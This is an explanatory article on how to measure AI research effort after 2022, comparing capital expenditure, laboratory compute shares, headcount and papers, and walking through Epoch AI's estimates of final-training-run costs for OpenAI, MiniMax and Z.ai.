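# Measuring AI research effort after 2022 in dollars, researchers, compute and papers

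## What is research effort, and why is it hard to measure?

Research effort is the people, computing power and money that a field uses in a given period to find improvements. In artificial intelligence (AI), a handful of companies account for much of this effort, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They develop their models on specialised chips in data centres that can cost billions of dollars. Investment in chips and data centres rose sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

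Numbers like these don't measure how much harder people are looking for better methods. A new data centre may be used only to answer customers' questions, and a new employee at a laboratory may sell subscriptions. Measuring research effort requires separating the resources used for research from those used for everything else.

### Why the amount of effort matters

The question comes from the economics of growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, meaning the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. Its best example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as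 much to it.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If effort has multiplied since 2022 while models have improved at a steady pace, improvements are getting harder to find. With steady progress, a tenfold rise in effort means that research productivity has fallen by 90%, and a twofold rise means that it has fallen by half. The choice of effort measure therefore largely determines the estimated fall in productivity.

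Past effort also affects how much remains to be found. Researchers usually try the easy and promising ideas first, so a field that thousands of people have studied for years should have fewer easy gains left than one that few have looked at. This matters for forecasts because the leading companies aim to automate AI research, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The gains from adding many automated researchers would depend partly on how much human researchers have left to find.

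Heavy research effort is some evidence that the easy gains are gone, but it isn't proof. Rival laboratories keep their results from each other and probably run many of the same experiments, so total effort probably overstates how many different ideas they have tested. New hardware can also let researchers test ideas that they couldn't test before because the benefits only appear in very large models.

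### Inputs and outputs, flows and stocks

The inputs to research are people, computing power and money, and the outputs are papers, new techniques and better models. Research productivity is output relative to input, so calculating it requires a single accurate number for each.

Measuring research effort, which is an input, by an output such as papers can be misleading. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff and stops publishing in the same year. Its paper count falls to zero even though its effort has doubled. Or suppose it keeps publishing, but good results have become twice as hard to get, so twice the staff write the same number of papers as before. Someone who measures effort by counting papers would miss both the increase in effort and the fall in productivity.

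A second distinction is between a flow, which is an amount per period, and a stock, which is an amount at a moment. The two are easy to confuse because most inputs to AI research come in both forms. A laboratory's headcount is a stock of people who supply a flow of working years, and its chips are a stock that supplies a flow of computation. Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets, is a flow that adds to the stock of chips. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth rate describes additions to that stock. If the additions stayed constant from now on, their growth rate would drop to zero, but the number of chips in service would keep rising as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones.

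Knowledge is a stock too, and statisticians estimate it by adding up past research spending and allowing for the part that has lost its value. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$K_t = (1-\delta)K_{t-1} + I_t$$

where $K_t$ is the stock of knowledge at the end of year $t$, $I_t$ is that year's investment in research, and $\delta$ is the share of the old stock that goes out of date each year.

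The choice between flow and accumulated total depends on whether the question is how hard the field is searching now or how thoroughly it has searched already. In a fast-growing field, the two are closer than one might expect. If effort is 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive years, the total is 15, and more than half of it comes from the last year. If AI research effort has been doubling annually, most of the effort to date is very recent.

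### How a laboratory develops and serves a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting those numbers until its outputs improve. The training that produces a finished model comes late in development.

Chan and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers choose what to try, design an experiment (which mostly means writing code and assembling data), run it, and analyse the results. A typical experiment might train a small model with one change, such as a different mix of data or network arrangement. If the change helps, the team tries it on a larger model, since many changes that help small models don't help larger ones. Laboratories also generate data, often by having an existing model write training examples for a new one, and they train some models that they never release.

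The next category is the final training run, which directly produces a released model. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it did not count rehearsals, which engineers call "derisking runs", as final training runs. A final run begins with a long phase called pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. A later phase, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

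Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Chatbots use inference to answer customers, but companies also use it in training and research. Models generate synthetic training data and make attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and AI agents now write code for a laboratory's own researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies report internal inference separately from the computing they use for customers.

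Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on development compute, which is all the computing they use to develop models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate this share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also a Chinese company. Adding up the cost of the final training run for every released model would therefore miss most of the work. The shares would probably be somewhat higher if measured in arithmetic operations instead of money, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for someone to fix a bug.

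### The official definition and where it fits badly

Governments have had a standard for counting research for more than half a century. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes it, and statistical offices around the world use it. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines research and development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", along with work that devises new applications of existing knowledge. An activity must meet all five criteria: it must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome and systematic (planned and budgeted), and others must be able to reproduce or take over its results.

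Much of the work in an AI laboratory easily counts as research. This includes failed experiments, and also secret work if the company records the results for its own researchers. Work on the product is harder to classify.

Under the manual's rules, designing, building and testing a prototype counts as R&D until the tests succeed, and building copies afterwards does not. This rule is workable for a pump but hard to apply to a language model, because the final training run builds the prototype, the prototype is itself the product on sale, and copying it costs almost nothing. The closest case in the manual is the first nuclear power station or icebreaker of a new line, which its owner may use for research and ordinary service at the same time. The OECD counts only the additional cost that comes from the experimental nature of such a project. To follow that rule, a laboratory would have to divide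 the cost of a single training run into an experimental part and a routine part, which even the engineers in charge might not be able to do.

The OECD's requirement that R&D be novel is also hard to apply to AI companies. A company's findings must be new to the company and not already in use in its industry, and the OECD explicitly excludes copying and reverse engineering. AI companies do a good deal of both. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A company may well count the computing for such work as R&D, although the work adds little to what the industry knows. Secrecy makes novelty even harder to judge. A laboratory that spends a year rediscovering a rival's unpublished technique has done real research, but neither company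 can tell that the work was duplicated.

The manual also ties creativity to human beings, so an R&D project needs a contribution from a researcher. Taken literally, this requirement would mean that a laboratory whose AI agents did all the research was doing no R&D, even if it was discovering more than ever. The OECD's draft guidance on software, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), acknowledges that automation could make the steps of machine learning routine, which would put their status as R&D in doubt.

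The same draft considers each phase of a machine learning project. Preparing data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Building and training the model is in most cases "at best" experimental development, the most applied of the OECD's three types of R&D. Evaluation counts if it resolves the right kind of uncertainty, and there is a strong presumption against counting maintenance. These distinctions are sensible, but they rely on companies keeping records that match them, and some companies decline to separate their costs this way. The OECD gives the example of Amazon, which told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any separation of its research costs from its other development costs would be imprecise.

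### Five candidates and four tests

With no official series that isolates AI research, people who study the field fall back on whatever they can find. Five quantities come up again and again:

- Capital expenditure is the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, which accountants record at the time of purchase.
- A laboratory's budget is what a developer such as OpenAI spends in a year on salaries, computing and everything else.
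- Experiment compute is the computing power that goes into developing models, minus the final training runs.
- Research headcount is the number of people who work on improving AI systems.
- Publication counts are tallies of papers, and they alone among the five measure an output.

A good measure of research effort excludes activity that isn't research. In a researcher headcount, Chan and colleagues would not include staff who build products and features on top of existing models, or anyone in business, operations, marketing and legal roles. A company's total number of employees includes all of these people. Measures of money and chips should also exclude non-research uses, the largest of which is serving customers.

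A measure of research effort can leave out important laboratories. The capital expenditure total in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. This includes Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any Chinese developer. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing is counted indirectly, because cloud companies buy chips and rent them out; in 2024 OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a list of who owns the chips is a poor guide to who is doing research on them.

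A measure should also keep its meaning when prices change. Denain and Wu put the rental price of one chip at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so $100 million could buy anywhere from about 33 million to 67 million hours. Similarly, if laboratories double everyone's pay to poach one another's staff, spending on researchers doubles but the amount of research stays the same. Ratios can also mislead. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing's share of R&D spending as a sign of automation, but they warn that the share could also rise because of larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste.

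Finally, a measure has to rest on data that outsiders can observe. Chan and colleagues class data on how companies use their computing power as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively its researchers use it. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI rest on documents that investors received and journalists saw, and they group "training" and "research" spending together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two. MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their R&D computing bills only because they were about to list their shares in Hong Kong. Headcount is easier to find, since people post their jobs on LinkedIn. Capital expenditure is easier still, because listed companies publish it every quarter, but they don't say how many of the chips will be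 used for experiments.

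## How much of the industry's capital spending reaches research?

Most of the industry's capital spending doesn't go into research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research and model development used perhaps 5% to 7% of the AI computing capacity running worldwide. The combined share for the five laboratories with the most computing power was, by a rough estimate, a fifth.

### What the largest companies spend

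Most published totals cover the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives annual figures, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives recent quarterly totals for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a total for the latest quarter for the same companies except Oracle.

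| Period | Capital expenditure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | Vanguard |
| 2023 | $154 billion | Vanguard |
| 2024 | $241 billion | Vanguard |
| 2025 | $416 billion | Vanguard |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $140.6 billion | Epoch AI, five companies |
| First quarter of 2026 | $156.1 billion | Epoch AI, five companies |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | Fitzgerald, four companies |

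Spending in the latest quarter was 84% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, and Fitzgerald's four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Other totals for the year are larger because they cover more companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reaches $828 billion by including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

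Definitions of capital spending also differ. In *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, Goldman (2026) put four companies' spending in the first quarter of 2026 at just over $130 billion, about $25 billion below Epoch AI's total for five. Oracle, the fifth company, accounts for part of the gap, and leases probably account for much of the rest. Microsoft includes new finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) in its capital spending, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. For consistency, Epoch AI counts both cash payments and new finance leases, using each company's regulatory filings. On that basis, spending grew about 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

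### What the money buys

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* lists trucks, warehouses and a satellite constellation among the things included in Amazon's total. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026, and that division also runs ordinary websites and databases. None of the five companies discloses how much of its capital expenditure is for AI.

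Total capital expenditure is least reliable as a measure of AI effort in the early part of the period. It fell slightly in 2023, yet Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The companies were presumably cutting other spending while they bought AI chips.

Even capital spending on AI pays for more than chips. Microsoft's physical assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI found that servers and other IT equipment made up 57% of the growth and buildings 39%. Some capital expenditure also replaces old equipment and may add little capacity.

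New chips take time to install. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025. When sales are growing quickly, even a short delay means that a large share of all chips ever sold are not yet running. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each with the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The industry had sold about 20 million of these units by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

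Much of the computing capacity in operation serves outside customers. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. However, the capacity they rent out can't all be excluded from research, because their cloud customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

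Companies also use AI chips in older businesses. Meta runs large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 it said most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes those systems. Laboratories also use a large part of their own compute to run inference for customers.

### Purchases, depreciation and promises

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset, such as a server, over the years a company expects to use it. Alphabet expects data centres to last seven to 40 years and servers and networking equipment to last six, so $60 billion of servers would add $10 billion a year to its costs for six years.

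Capital expenditure and depreciation diverge widely in a boom. Suppose a company buys $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion of servers in three successive years. Its capital expenditure in the third year is $40 billion. If it spreads the cost of each purchase evenly over six years, starting in the year of purchase, its depreciation in the third year is about $11.7 billion. Depreciation is closer to the cost of the equipment in use that year, so it is the better guide to current research effort if someone can separate research from other uses.

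A weakness of using depreciation is that it depends on the company's estimate of how long its assets will last. BTW Media reports that Microsoft is extending the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. For a $15 billion building, this would cut the annual charge from $1 billion to $600 million.

Purchase commitments reflect current research spending even less, because they are promises to pay in the future. Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of them when it filed to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of the money is for compute and infrastructure. The commitments run to 2045, and only $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045*). Anthropic has since raised the total to $900.9 billion and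 expects about half of it to fall due before the end of 2030.

Some of the promises are also firmer than others. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the original total is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

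Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, its $895 billion in commitments would take more than 22 years to spend. Counting the commitments as one year's spending would overstate Anthropic's annual compute spending more than twentyfold, and its spending on research compute by even more, because some of the compute serves customers.

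Adding commitments to capital expenditure can also count the same chips twice. If Google buys chips to fulfil a contract with Anthropic, the purchase is part of Google's capital expenditure and the contract is part of Anthropic's commitments. Other projects are missing from the hyperscalers' totals. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Its lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Separate companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the same expansion.

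### How much compute the laboratories use

A more direct approach is to estimate how much of the world's running AI compute each laboratory can use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably had less than half between them.

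The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into a number of chips. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1.45 kilowatts. A newer GB200 draws about 2.09 kilowatts but has roughly 2.5 times the peak speed. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity contained the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. The result is about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

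A separate calculation used spending instead of power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the rental prices of the time. This agrees well with the estimate based on power, which is reassuring because the two rely on different disclosures.

Dividing 1.74 million by the 16 million or 12 million units then running gives 11% or 14.5%, so most of the 10% to 15% range reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to install. The range excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, which might add about a quarter to OpenAI's total. Those chips serve customers, and OpenAI can't redirect them to research.

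The combined share of the five laboratories is less certain. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had about 20% to 30% of running compute. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumed that roughly half of each company's compute went to its AI laboratory, which would add about 15 percentage points to the combined share. Outsiders know little about how either company divides its chips. Epoch AI's later estimates put Google DeepMind's share of Google's running compute anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

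Those later estimates, from September, don't change the conclusion. Epoch AI's central figures for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's 16 million. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, to companies running freely downloadable models, and to other uses such as advertising, image generation, biology and robotics.

### From world capacity to OpenAI's research

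Two more figures help estimate how much of OpenAI's share goes to research. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between development and inference, and in 2024 it spent about a tenth of its development budget on final training runs. The last two columns of the table below show each amount as a share of the world's running AI compute.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share if installation takes one quarter | Share if it takes two quarters |
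|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | n/a | n/a |
| Chips running | 16 million or 12 million | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's total compute | 1.74 million | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI's development compute (half) | 870,000 | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI's final training runs (a tenth of that) | 87,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Subtracting the final runs leaves about 780,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, data generation and unreleased models. That is 5% to 6.5% of running AI compute.

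The calculation assumes that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only its computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is about 90% likely. If the number also covers cooling and other building systems, OpenAI had fewer chips, possibly just over 1 million H100-equivalents, and the values in every later row fall in proportion.

The table applies an even split between development and customers to capacity in December, but that split comes from spending over the whole of 2025. OpenAI had used a larger share for development in 2024. If the shift towards customers continued during 2025, development had less than half of capacity by December.

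The one-tenth share is older and describes spending, so using it here assumes that the ratio held for another year and that a dollar bought as much capacity for experiments as for final runs. An error here would matter less, because experiments and the other work would still have about 700,000 H100-equivalents if final runs took a fifth of development compute. All these figures measure available capacity, so they count chips in full even when they are idle between experiments.

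The share is similar when measured in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $72 billion. Development's half of that, $36 billion, is about 4.5% of the $811 billion in capital expenditure that Vanguard reports for 2023 to 2025. This is only a rough check, because the $38 billion is a recent price and some of the chips OpenAI uses belong to smaller cloud companies.

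If the other four laboratories, like OpenAI, used half of their compute for development, the five together would have had about 3 million H100-equivalents for it, or 19% of running AI compute. Half may be too low for Anthropic, which spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The 19% is a guess at the leading laboratories' share, and it is a low estimate for the field because it leaves out universities, Chinese companies and every smaller developer.

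### What capital expenditure is good for

Capital expenditure overstates the amount of research but probably understates how fast the leading laboratories' research compute has grown. Research's share of capital expenditure has changed a great deal, so the two haven't grown at the same rate. Vanguard's annual total rose 2.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, while OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. AI took a growing part of the hyperscalers' budgets, OpenAI took a growing part of the world's AI compute, and each dollar bought more computing power as chips improved.

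Capital spending is more useful for looking ahead. Companies announce their spending plans months in advance, and the servers they buy should run for about six years. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the five hyperscalers will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. A shortage of cash may slow this growth. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing only 23%. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, so further growth will increasingly depend on borrowing or selling shares.

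For now, a laboratory's compute can grow faster than the industry's if it takes a larger share of the chips, but this can't last long. Epoch AI considers two leading laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply. To keep quadrupling it, capital expenditure would have to more than double every year. A forecast of capital expenditure would then be close to a forecast of the laboratories' total compute, but not of how much they keep for research.

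## How does Epoch estimate what a laboratory spends on research compute?

Epoch AI starts with a company's total bill for developing models and subtracts its own estimate of what the final training runs cost. For OpenAI in 2024, the bill was about $5 billion and the final runs cost about $480 million. That leaves roughly $4.5 billion for experiments, data generation and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs were almost certainly the smaller part of the bill, but their share could plausibly be half or double the published 9.6%.

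### OpenAI's bill for 2024

The OpenAI estimate is based on documents that the company gave investors in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, The Information and The New York Times used these documents to report three computing costs for that year: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and a $1 billion charge for research compute. OpenAI was amortising the research compute, or spreading its cost over several years in the accounts, so the $1 billion was only one year's share of a larger sum. Nobody reported how many years the cost was spread over.

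Epoch AI assumed two years. On that assumption, OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, which brings development compute to $5 billion and all compute, including inference, to $6.8 billion. The two-year figure is a guess. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that the meaning of the charge isn't entirely clear, but that its argument would still hold with four years. In the table, only the number of years changes, and the cost of final runs stays at $480 million.

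| Years the charge covers | Research compute bought in 2024 | Development compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12.0% |
| 2 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| 3 | $3 billion | $6 billion | 8.0% |
| 4 | $4 billion | $7 billion | 6.9% |

Multiplying the charge by the number of years is also correct only if the whole $1 billion came from purchases made in 2024. Suppose OpenAI bought $500 million of research compute in 2023 and $1.5 billion in 2024, and spread each purchase over two years. The charge for 2024 would be $250 million plus $750 million, the same $1 billion, but doubling it would give $2 billion when the year's purchases were $1.5 billion. If OpenAI had bought the same amount every year, the charge would equal the annual purchases. OpenAI was growing quickly, so with a two-year schedule the right number is probably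 between $1 billion and $2 billion. It's also odd that OpenAI had research compute to amortise, since it rented nearly all its chips.

Other evidence also suggests that $6.8 billion is a little high. *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025), a TechCrunch article, cites earlier reports that OpenAI's total compute bill for 2024 was about $5.6 billion. That is close to the $5.8 billion sum of the three reported costs before adjusting for amortisation. Epoch AI later converted the $6.8 billion into chips at the rental prices of the time and got 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, whereas the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed implies only 384,000. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this comparison is only weak evidence that $6.8 billion is too high.

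OpenAI's audited accounts don't show how much research compute it bought in 2024. Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company's research and development expense that year was $7.81 billion, which includes salaries as well as computing. Whatever the schedule, that total would include $3 billion for training and the $1 billion instalment, leaving $3.8 billion for staff and everything else. The accounts are therefore compatible with the reported inputs.

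### Choosing which training runs to count

A laboratory pays for a training run months before customers see the result. Epoch AI accounts for this delay by matching a year's spending to the models that came out in a year-long window starting one quarter later. For OpenAI's 2024 spending, the window ran from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The models in that window included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the first of OpenAI's "o-series" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch counted one of these, o3, because OpenAI announced a preview of it in December 2024.

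The one-quarter lag that Epoch AI assumes between training and release makes a big difference to the result. If it had matched 2024 spending to 2024 releases, it would have left out GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 and was by far the most expensive model in the group. The final runs' share would then have been about 2%. Including GPT-4.5 is clearly right, since OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024. But those dates would put about five months between the end of training and release, so one quarter is only a rule of thumb.

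The resulting share compares a year's final runs with a year's development spending. It doesn't give the full cost of developing GPT-4.5, because some of the experiments OpenAI paid for in 2024 must have been for later models, and some of the work behind GPT-4.5 must have been done before 2024.

### The cost of GPT-4.5

The simplest way to price a training run is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent per chip. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* does this with historical cloud prices and also describes a second method, which adds up hardware and energy costs. The rental method suits OpenAI because it was renting its chips.

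For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better information about the chips than about how much arithmetic they did. It had satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate of the site's size. It set a low and a high value for each input, judging that the true value had a 10% chance of being below the low one and a 10% chance of being above the high one.

| Input | Low | High | Middle |
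|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | about 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | about 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | about $2.12 |

Each middle value here is the geometric mean of the low and high values (the square root of their product), the natural midpoint for a quantity that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. Multiplying 63,000 chips by 122 days and 24 hours a day gives about 184 million chip-hours. At $2.12 per chip-hour, the run cost about $390 million.

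Using every low value gives $130 million, and using every high value gives almost $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, because the inputs would all have to err in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, and each is about as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, there is a 90% chance that the cost was between about $170 million and $900 million. Epoch AI's later figures differ but fall within that range. Its article on GPT-5 uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and a footnote to the same passage puts the cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

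GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of the $480 million. The estimate for OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how many chips Microsoft had at one Arizona site and how long they ran. With the cost of OpenAI's other models fixed at about $90 million, the 90% range for GPT-4.5 alone would put the final runs' share between 5% and 20%.

### Turning arithmetic into dollars

For most models, Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations the training took and works out what they would have cost, because outsiders don't know the size of the cluster or the length of the run.

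One way to count the operations starts from the model's design. As Epoch AI explains, passing one piece of data through a model takes about two operations for each connection in the network. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the connections and takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. That makes about six operations per connection for each piece of data. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with 50 billion connections on 10 trillion tokens would thus take

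$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

Many recent models use only some of their connections for each token, and for these the count includes only the connections in use.

The next step is to convert operations into chip-hours. Denain and Wu use this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

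Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume that training used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections between chips. Its peak is 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Because of the slower memory and connections, they put utilisation for pre-training at 15% to 35%, lower than Epoch AI normally assumes.

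At 23% utilisation, the middle of that range, an H800 does about 2.27×10¹⁴ operations a second, or 8.2×10¹⁷ an hour. The run of 3×10²⁴ operations therefore needs about 3.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $7.8 million at $2.12 an hour. The run would cost $3.6 million with the best utilisation and the lowest price, and $16.9 million with the worst utilisation and the highest price.

The number of operations is often just as uncertain. Epoch AI's range was 1×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ for GPT-4o and 1×10²⁴ to 1×10²⁶, a factor of 100, for Sora Turbo. It assumed that the extra training for the o-series took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the models they started from. This uncertainty matters much less for OpenAI's total than for the cost of Sora Turbo alone, because GPT-4.5 cost so much more.

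The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, because much of it is inference, which achieves lower chip utilisation than ordinary training. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The copy in Epoch AI's newsletter repeats both ranges, and it is unclear from either version which range Denain and Wu used in their calculations.

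The middle of the first range is 10% and the middle of the second is about 3.2%, so reinforcement learning is about three times as expensive under the second. If a tenth of the operations in the example run were reinforcement learning, the whole run would cost $8.8 million under the first range and $12.7 million under the second. The choice of range hardly matters for a model with little reinforcement learning, but this phase has been growing quickly, and the choice could substantially change the estimated cost of a recent reasoning model.

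A smaller discrepancy concerns chip speed. MiniMax trained one model in the sample, MiniMax-M2, in a faster 8-bit format. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513×10¹⁵ operations a second for the H800 in this format, while Epoch AI's later work on chip users gives the H100 a peak of 1.979×10¹⁵. If the two chips have the same peak speed, M2's final run cost about a quarter less than Denain and Wu estimated.

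### What the simulation does

Denain and Wu run a Monte Carlo simulation, a method that repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. In each of 50,000 repetitions, they draw a utilisation and a price, plus an operation count for any model whose count is uncertain, and add up the cost of all the company's final runs. The middle total is the median estimate, and the range that contains the central 90% of the totals is the 90% interval.

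Epoch drew utilisation and price from log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. A log-normal quantity is never negative and is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. The ends of each stated range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so sampled prices can still fall below $1.50 or above $3.00.

Each draw uses the same price and utilisation for every model. Denain and Wu reason that these depend mostly on the market and the period, so if they have underestimated the rental price for one MiniMax model, they have probably underestimated it for the others. Separate draws for each model would let the errors cancel out and make the total look more certain than it is. With shared values, uncertainty over price and pre-training utilisation makes the total uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, at 90% confidence.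 Separate draws would make that factor appear to be only about 1.4 for a company with four equally expensive runs.

Sharing the draws is the safer assumption, though it's a bit too strong for utilisation. Utilisation improves as engineers get better at keeping chips busy, and it also varies with the kind of model.

### Results for MiniMax and Z.ai

The method starts from better data for MiniMax and Z.ai, because their spending figures come from their stock-market filings. They also publish most of their models, which makes it easier to count operations. The costs of final runs in the table are calculated from the published shares.

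| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Period of model releases | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final training runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

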